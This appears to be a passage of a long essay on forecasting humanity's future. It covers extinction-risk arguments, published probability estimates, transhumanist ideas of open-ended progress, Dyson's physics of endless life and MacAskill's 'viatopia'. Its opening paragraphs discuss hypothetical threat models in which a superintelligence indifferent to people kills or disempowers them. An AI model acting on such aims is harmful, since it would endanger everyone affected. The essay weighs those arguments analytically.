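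Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the case for expecting extinction a "daisy chain of thought experiments". A more specific weakness is that the many paths to extinction share their premises. A visitor may expect to reach the airport by one of a thousand routes, but every such forecast fails if the driver wants to go to the beach. Likewise, showing that a superintelligence indifferent to humans could kill them in many ways doesn't show that it would be indifferent. Present systems learn from human writing and pick up human traits from it. That doesn't guarantee kindness, but it makes whether a superintelligence would be indifferent an open question about training, which researchers can study.

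A machine that cared even slightly about people might let them survive. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine with the whole solar system would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. That is a fair objection to the view that people would be safe simply because sparing them takes so little, though many billionaires do give away small fractions of their wealth. How much a trained mind would care about people, and whether it would want them to live as they wish, again depends on its goals.

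Nielsen suggested another reason in 1998 that humans might survive, which is that we are vastly more intelligent than bacteria but have never come close to dominating them. Vinge liked the comparison and added that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he also said that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our neighbourhood, which makes the idea less reassuring. The comparison also overstates human resilience. Bacteria survive because they are everywhere, multiply within hours and keep their hosts alive, and people have none of these advantages relative to machines.

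The argument's track record is hard to judge because it yields few near-term predictions. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, one participant compares demanding such predictions to expecting climate scientists to forecast the weather. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because climate scientists can check their models against a century of measurements, while there are no earlier superintelligences to check this argument against.

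Extinction seems easier to foresee than survival partly because the outcomes being compared are not equally broad. "Everyone is dead" covers an enormous number of futures, while "people flourish" covers relatively few, so extinction looks like the default if people don't flourish. But "some people are alive" is as broad as "everyone is dead", and it includes futures in which a few thousand humans live in a reserve. An argument that a superintelligence probably won't give people a good life therefore doesn't show that it will leave no one alive.

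### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom sorts the possible long-term futures into four kinds: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and a posthuman condition. He defines the posthuman condition as any change as radical as, for example, a life expectancy above 500 years. He argues that extinction and the posthuman condition become more probable the further ahead one looks, while the other two become less probable.

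Repeated collapse needs a peculiar cause, one strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone, and no civilisation may ever learn to avoid it. A plateau needs something that stops technology everywhere, permanently, without itself transforming human life. Bostrom thinks a plateau might last rather longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable government with total surveillance could maintain it.

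If each century brings a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 3 percent chance of a posthuman condition, and we ignore what happens after either outcome, the chance that people still live in something like the present condition after 10,000 years is 0.6 percent. There is a 40 percent chance that they have died out and a 60 percent chance that they have become posthuman. Changing both rates by the same factor changes the date but hardly affects the final split. So it is easy to foresee that the present human condition will end, if the rates don't fall toward zero, but hard to foresee which outcome will end it, because that depends on the ratio between two rates that nobody has measured.

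Of the two favoured futures, extinction and posthumanity, only extinction is permanent, since posthumans could lose their technology or die out. Posthumanity can keep its share of the probability over very long periods only if the risk to posthumans falls quickly, the same condition that applies to people in the table of survival chances.

### What the estimates say

Published estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because they cover different events. In 2003 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave even odds that "our present civilisation" would survive the century, but Bostrom reports this as the odds that humanity will survive. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six covers any existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Torres cites estimates of roughly 16 to 30 percent for extinction this century, but the medians in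 the 2022 forecasting tournament were far lower.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity does not survive | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | No limit | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century | About 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% (median) |
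| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment | A century | 5% (median) |

Leslie's estimate of 30 percent over five centuries equals about 7 percent a century if the risk is constant. That is close to the experts' figure, but Leslie's estimate relies partly on the doomsday argument. For extinction caused by AI alone, the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38 percent and its AI experts gave 3 percent. Bostrom suspects that books exaggerate the danger, because scholars who think it is severe are more likely to write them.

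Discussion doesn't narrow disagreement much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks examining each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. They disagreed much less about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent, so much of their disagreement was apparently about timing.

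None of these numbers is a frequency, and the nearest thing to a base rate comes from natural dangers. A species with a 1 percent risk of extinction per century would have had about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years, as humans have, so the natural risk to humans is probably much smaller than that. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look back on it, but the lifespans of other mammal species also suggest a low natural risk. Even the superforecasters' 1 percent is about 200 times the typical mammal species' risk per century, so nearly all of it must reflect a judgement about new technology. Such a number is best read as a degree of belief, useful for comparing dangers or deciding how much to spend on them.

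Nobody can score estimates of the probability of extinction in the usual way, because a forecast of 0 percent gets a perfect Brier score in every future where anyone survives to calculate it.

Researchers can at least test the reasoning behind an estimate of extinction risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the risk. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent and would raise it to 10 percent after a warning sign that has a 20 percent chance of appearing. To be consistent, the expert must lower the estimate to 1.25 percent if the sign does not appear. Researchers can then check whether the sign appears and whether the expert revises the estimate accordingly, but they still have to take the expert's word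 for how strongly the sign points to extinction.

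## What does it mean to see humanity as an open-ended process?

Many transhumanists regard present-day humans as a stage in a process that people can steer and need never finish. They hope that history never reaches a final state, whereas Christians, Comte and people who expect extinction all describe one that it will reach.

### From Pico to extropia

In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that every other creature has a fixed nature, while Adam has none and must shape himself. Adam can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine. Pico let Adam choose what to become, but assumed that everyone already knew the highest and lowest possibilities.

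In a book published in 1795, after his death, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet suggested that human improvement might have no limit. He thought people would never become immortal, but that the average lifespan might keep growing. He also saw that growth "without limit" can mean two things. Suppose people live for 80 years, the next generation gains 20 more, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. Lifespan then rises forever but never passes 120. It could eventually pass any given figure only if the gains shrank more slowly or not at all.

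Bostrom (2005) notes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that after Darwin, people found it easier to see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution than as its endpoint. In 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that the whole species could transcend itself, and suggested calling this outlook "transhumanism", meaning "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

Max More, the philosopher who expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity, drops Huxley's condition that man remain man in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. He considers human nature one point on an evolutionary path and wants people to be free to become posthuman. He uses "extropy" as a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) puts "perpetual progress" first among seven principles and describes it as growing "in healthy directions without bound".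 In a talk, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More recalled that an earlier name, boundless expansion, had made people think he wanted to pave over the universe.

More proposes replacing utopia with "extropia", a set of goals that recede as a society approaches them. He thinks critics who accuse transhumanists of wanting perfection have confused it with continual improvement. He argues that even the standard of perfection should change along the way. He suggests that people formed their idea of God by magnifying human abilities, so better minds might come up with a better idea.

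Endless improvement threatens the identity of the person who goes through it. Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's commentators in 1998, observed that changing something familiar beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement. He called this "death forward", and proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. Vinge raised the same difficulty when he remarked that he would have to become something much greater to live a billion years. He didn't object to this, but he noted that immortality was then "not quite what it might have seemed".

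The philosopher Bernard Williams posed the problem as a dilemma in 1973. Someone who lives forever either keeps the same character and gets bored, or changes so much that it is unclear whether the same person has survived. Chislenko's advice may make such a change less frightening, but it doesn't show that the person survives it. A caterpillar can turn into a butterfly or be eaten by wasp larvae, and both processes are continuous, so continuity alone doesn't guarantee survival.

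### No goal, no end, no forecast

People who call humanity open-ended may mean that it has no goal fixed in advance, that it will never reach a final state, or that nobody can foresee its course. Although these claims are easy to confuse, none implies either of the others, as four simple cases show.

| Process | Goal fixed in advance? | Final state? | Foreseeable course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species evolves and dies out | No | Yes | No |
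| A pendulum swings without friction | No | No | Yes |
| A computer prints the digits of π for ever | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kasparov beats a weaker player | Yes | Yes | No |

A process can lack a goal, never end, or be hard to predict, and none of these implies the others. Evolution has no goal, yet most species that ever lived have gone extinct. A pendulum has no goal either, but anyone can work out where it will be next week. A computer programmed to print output forever has an exact goal and will never finish, but a faster computer could predict what it will print next. Kasparov's chess moves are hard to predict, although everyone knows that he wants to win and that the game will end.

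More's idea of perpetual progress denies a final state and a fixed destination, but it doesn't imply that the future is unforeseeable. He says that transhumanism requires no specific prediction, only a commitment to a general direction. A direction is still useful to a forecaster, because if people keep seeking longer lives and greater intelligence, and succeed, their descendants will live longer and be more intelligent, whatever else happens. The event horizon thesis concerns only foresight, so it is compatible with a posthuman world that people today can't foresee but that quickly settles into a permanent state.

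### Novelty that an observer can learn from

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a definition that ties open-endedness to prediction. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start with a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time *t* tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the average error of that prediction. The series is *novel* if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some still later *T*′ for which

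$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T).$$

An observer who stops learning today will therefore always have something harder to predict ahead of them. The series is *learnable* if seeing more of it always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

A television that shows random noise fails the test. Once viewers have learned the odds of each pattern, nothing that follows is any harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels also fails, because watching the old channels doesn't help viewers predict the next one. The result also depends on who is watching. A mouse can't learn from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and an alien who knows far more about flight might find nothing new in them.

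Under this definition, an open-ended process can't settle into a final state, because once a series stops changing, its later members are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. The process can still have a fixed goal. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, although its only goal was to win at Go. As it trained, it kept finding new strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier strategies.

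The definition implies less about foresight than it seems to. The error has to keep growing with distance, but it may approach a ceiling, as lifespan does in the example with a limit of 120 years. This rule satisfies both conditions:

$$\ell(t,T) = c\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

If *c* is 10 percent, the average error stays below 10 percent however far ahead the observer looks, so an open-ended process can be predicted indefinitely far ahead with only a modest error. If *c* is large, and a forecast is useful only while its error is below half of *c*, the observer can see ahead to *T* = 2*t*. They can see as far ahead as they have already watched, so after a hundred years of watching they can forecast the next hundred. Their horizon moves further into the future as they keep watching, as some of Vinge's critics on the Extropians mailing list thought it would.

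Vinge's strong claim, that things past the singularity are "completely unknowable", conflicts with seeing humanity as an open-ended process. If people could learn nothing from what greater minds produced, the series would be like the unrelated television channels. Hughes and colleagues say that an AI system would stop being open-ended for humans if they could no longer understand its products. It might still be open-ended for posthumans. Anyone who calls the future both open-ended and unknowable therefore has to specify which observers each description applies to.

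A process can also stop being open-ended for an observer who forgets. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a well-chosen order keeps learning until they begin to forget, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues think human technology stays open-ended for humans because people compress what they know into a form that society can retain. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is novel, but somebody still has to compress it into such a form.

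A process may be open-ended for only a limited time. DeepMind's agent AdA trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but after about a month it produced little new behaviour. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition but places AI systems on a continuum, from models that never change to agents that keep developing.

### Kurzweil's last epoch and Pearce's end of suffering

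Some transhumanist visions look like endpoints. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth and last, intelligence spreads until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe, which "wakes up".

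Kurzweil's six epochs, like Comte's stages, follow a fixed sequence, which gives history a goal and a partly foreseeable course. But a universe full of computers could go on computing, so the sixth epoch is a final state only if minds with a fixed amount of hardware eventually run out of new thoughts.

More claims that transhumanists don't seek perfection, but he allows one possible exception, the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering. Pearce, whom Rubin (2008) quotes at length in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, expects people to redesign their brains so that they are always happy. He thinks they would then have a duty to do the same for other animals, and even to seek out and end suffering elsewhere in the universe.

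Ending suffering would not have to end history, just as eradicating smallpox did not. Pearce has suggested that people could still feel better or worse depending on how events went, but within a range that was always pleasant. He also suggests, however, that bliss might explain why no aliens have visited, since happy beings have less reason to put up with the inconvenience of space travel. Such a civilisation might stop developing without deciding to. Pearce's aim of ending suffering is also hard to reconcile with More's rule that people should revise their ideals as they go, because a civilisation free to revise that aim might bring suffering back.

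### Does the process lead anywhere better?

More believes that people have improved over the course of history, despite large steps back under Hitler and Stalin. Verdoux disputes this in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), arguing partly that danger has grown. Bostrom had listed 23 categories of existential risk, most of them products of technology, whereas Verdoux counts one or two before 1945. But the count is poor evidence of how much the danger has grown, because the length of such a list depends on how finely its author divides the dangers, and four of Bostrom's categories are catch-alls for unforeseen risks.

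Verdoux's better argument is that people credit technology with solving problems but forget that it created many of them. Supporters of the petrol car, for example, expected it to reduce pollution by clearing horse manure from the streets. If engineers build microscopic robots to destroy other microscopic robots that are eating the environment, people will be about as safe as they were before either kind existed.

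Verdoux also objects to the usual practice of measuring progress from a few centuries ago, as Kurzweil does. According to the anthropologist Mark Cohen, city-dwellers in Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and most disease-ridden people in history. Hunter-gatherers were healthier than many of the farmers who replaced them, and Verdoux thinks health did not really recover until the twentieth century. This undermines the idea that life has steadily improved, but not the evidence that it has improved recently. Nearly half the children in hunter-gatherer societies died before 15, compared with about 4 percent of children worldwide today.

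Verdoux still supports transhumanism, arguing that enhancement technologies make self-destruction more likely but that banning them would be riskier because it would drive the research underground. So a person can favour open-ended change without believing that humanity has progressed so far. Open-ended change also doesn't have to be progress, since Pico allowed that Adam might use his freedom to become a beast.

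Rubin objects to calling posthuman life "better". Transhumanists begin with aims that nearly everyone shares, such as health, happiness and long life. Rubin argues that human limits give these aims their meaning, so people who remove the limits no longer know what they are aiming at. Compassion, for example, matters among beings who have separate bodies and can suffer. Trying to become a better person is admirable because it is hard, and would be less admirable if people could buy the improvement. Rubin concludes that it takes faith to believe posthuman life would be good, because nobody can say what "good" would then mean.

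Bostrom's answer, which Rubin discusses, is to explore gradually. People could begin with modest enhancements, and might find that they already hold some posthuman values without fully understanding them. This reduces the difficulty that L. A. Paul finds in transformative choices, since people can judge a small change better than a large one. But a series of changes may not improve things overall, even if each one seems like an improvement when it is made. Suppose a society that values safety gives up freedom to get it. Its children grow up safe and bored, so they come to value adventure and give up safety for it. Their own children, tired of danger, value safety again. Society has then returned to its original values, although each generation made things better by its own standards.

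More would not count this as progress. He says a process that only goes in a circle can't give life meaning, and that it must have a positive direction. But if people may revise every ideal, they may also revise their idea of which direction is positive. So More needs at least one fixed standard, and the best candidate in his *Principles* is probably the freedom to criticise and experiment. Rubin would answer that nobody can know whether that freedom could exist in a posthuman world.

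### Can anything stay new for ever?

A memory of *N* bits has only 2ᴺ possible states, so a three-bit memory has eight. A machine that follows fixed rules and gets no outside input must return to an earlier state after at most 2ᴺ steps, and then repeat itself for ever. Random input could change the order of the states but not add new ones. A mind can therefore keep having new thoughts for ever only if its memory keeps growing.

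*Re: Life in an Open Universe*, a 1998 mailing-list post, suggests that the memory need only grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, since each extra bit doubles the number of states. Even 100 bits, at a billion steps a second, could go 40 trillion years without repeating. But a machine can avoid repeating just by counting, which is predictable and monotonous. To keep a full record of its experience as well, it needs storage that grows about as fast as the experience does. *Scientific Eschatology* describes immortality as hardly worthwhile for someone who must erase every trace of their origins to make room.

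In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson (1979) concluded that physics might allow endless life, and that a universe that expands for ever need not end in permanent stillness. The available energy would be finite, but colder creatures would need less of it. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on a structure that could be built from various materials, and that a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

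Cold creatures have trouble shedding their waste heat, so Dyson had them hibernate, thinking for a while and then cooling down while they slept. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, reproduce his calculation. If the temperature falls in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, and the creatures spend a shrinking share of their time awake to match, then

$$\text{time experienced} \propto \int t^{-2p}\,dt, \qquad \text{energy used} \propto \int t^{-3p}\,dt.$$

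When *p* is above 1/3 and no more than 1/2, the creatures experience an infinite amount of time but use a finite amount of energy. If *p* is 1/2, for example, then each time the universe becomes ten times as old, they experience as much time as in the previous period but use only 32 percent as much energy. They can therefore think forever and use less than one and a half times as much energy as they did in the first period.

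Dyson suggested storing memories in the angles between stars. An angle can vary continuously, so he expected it to hold more information as the universe expanded.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan fails. A sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A civilisation that can gather only a finite amount of matter also has a finite memory, so it must eventually erase something old to record anything new, and erasing uses energy. It could avoid this energy use by reshuffling the same data for ever, but they don't count that as life. Dyson's calculation also fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the 1998 discovery of this acceleration suggests it may. Faint background radiation would then set a temperature below which nothing could cool without using energy.

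Dyson welcomed the criticism, saying in NASA's *Life in the Universe* that it was "much better to be contradicted than to be ignored". He thought the answer might depend on whether life is digital or analog. A memory made of N separate switches is limited to 2ᴺ states, but an analog memory could store information in an angle, which has no smallest step. *Is Life Analog or Digital?* defines life as a material system that acquires, stores and processes information and uses it to organise its activities, a definition that covers both digital and analog life.

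Accelerating expansion is a problem for analog memory too. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, everything outside our supercluster of galaxies will have vanished from view. Gravity holds the remaining stars together, so the distances between them would not keep growing, and neither would a memory that relied on those distances.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) says that Krauss and Starkman showed that eternal life in our universe is impossible. They claim slightly less, since they allow that somebody might create new universes and move information into them, though they consider this very speculative. If they are right about our universe, More's growth "without bound" can't happen in it, and even the longest posthuman history here will eventually end. But they put the limit at 10⁵⁰ years or more, too far away to affect any plan people could make now.

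### Would anyone stay interested?

People might run out of interest long before they run out of memory. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines do every job better than people, and people can redesign their own minds. He distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. Engineers could eliminate the feeling, but someone who gazed happily at the same wall for a million years would still be leading a boring life.

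The supply of interesting things depends on how important they have to be. People can discover evolution only once, but they can keep writing songs and making friends for a very long time. Bostrom also thinks novelty is only one of the things that can make a life good, along with pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, goals people set themselves (as in games), and ties to other people and traditions.

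More thinks it is a mistake to ask how anyone would fill an infinite life, because nobody has to plan it all now. A person who hopes to unify physics may find in fifty years that somebody else has done it, and will look for something new. More also wants to be free to stop after five billion years if he has had enough. This is sensible advice for one person but works less well for a whole civilisation. Once somebody has unified physics, nobody else can be the first to do it. And if everyone eventually decided to stop, perpetual progress would end.

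### Viatopia

People who don't know where history should go still have to decide what to do next. William MacAskill suggests aiming for an intermediate stage that Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls "viatopia". A society at this stage is heading towards one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that an education will help.

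MacAskill rejects utopianism because earlier generations were sure of ideals that later ones found appalling. Popper recommended solving the most urgent problems one at a time, and More's *Principles* also favour piecemeal reform. MacAskill doubts that this is enough, because many huge problems would arrive together during a transition to superintelligence and people would need some way to rank them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and better coordinated.

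In the proposed viatopia, a society would have things it could use whatever it later decided to do, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help the society decide well, MacAskill adds that many futures should remain possible, better arguments should tend to win, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

A society can never reach extropia, but it could reach viatopia, conclude after long thought that it had found the best way to live, and settle on it permanently. MacAskill's proposal is therefore open-ended only in that it fixes no destination in advance. It also isn't neutral between destinations, because keeping society's options open is a loss for someone who wants to launch colony ships tomorrow or who believes that God has already settled the goal. For "better arguments" to win, there must be some standard for judging them, so Rubin's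 question about what "better" means applies here too.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post on his wider programme, doubts that people can predict how their actions will shape the far future. If governments signed space treaties now, for instance, they might miss the chance to write better ones later with a superintelligence's help. That is a reason to wait, which is much of what viatopia involves. But if governments wait, somebody may claim territory in space in the meantime. To keep their options open, people have to foresee which steps they could never undo. That is still much easier than foreseeing the best future. For example, people can tell that extinction is irreversible without knowing what humanity would otherwise have done.
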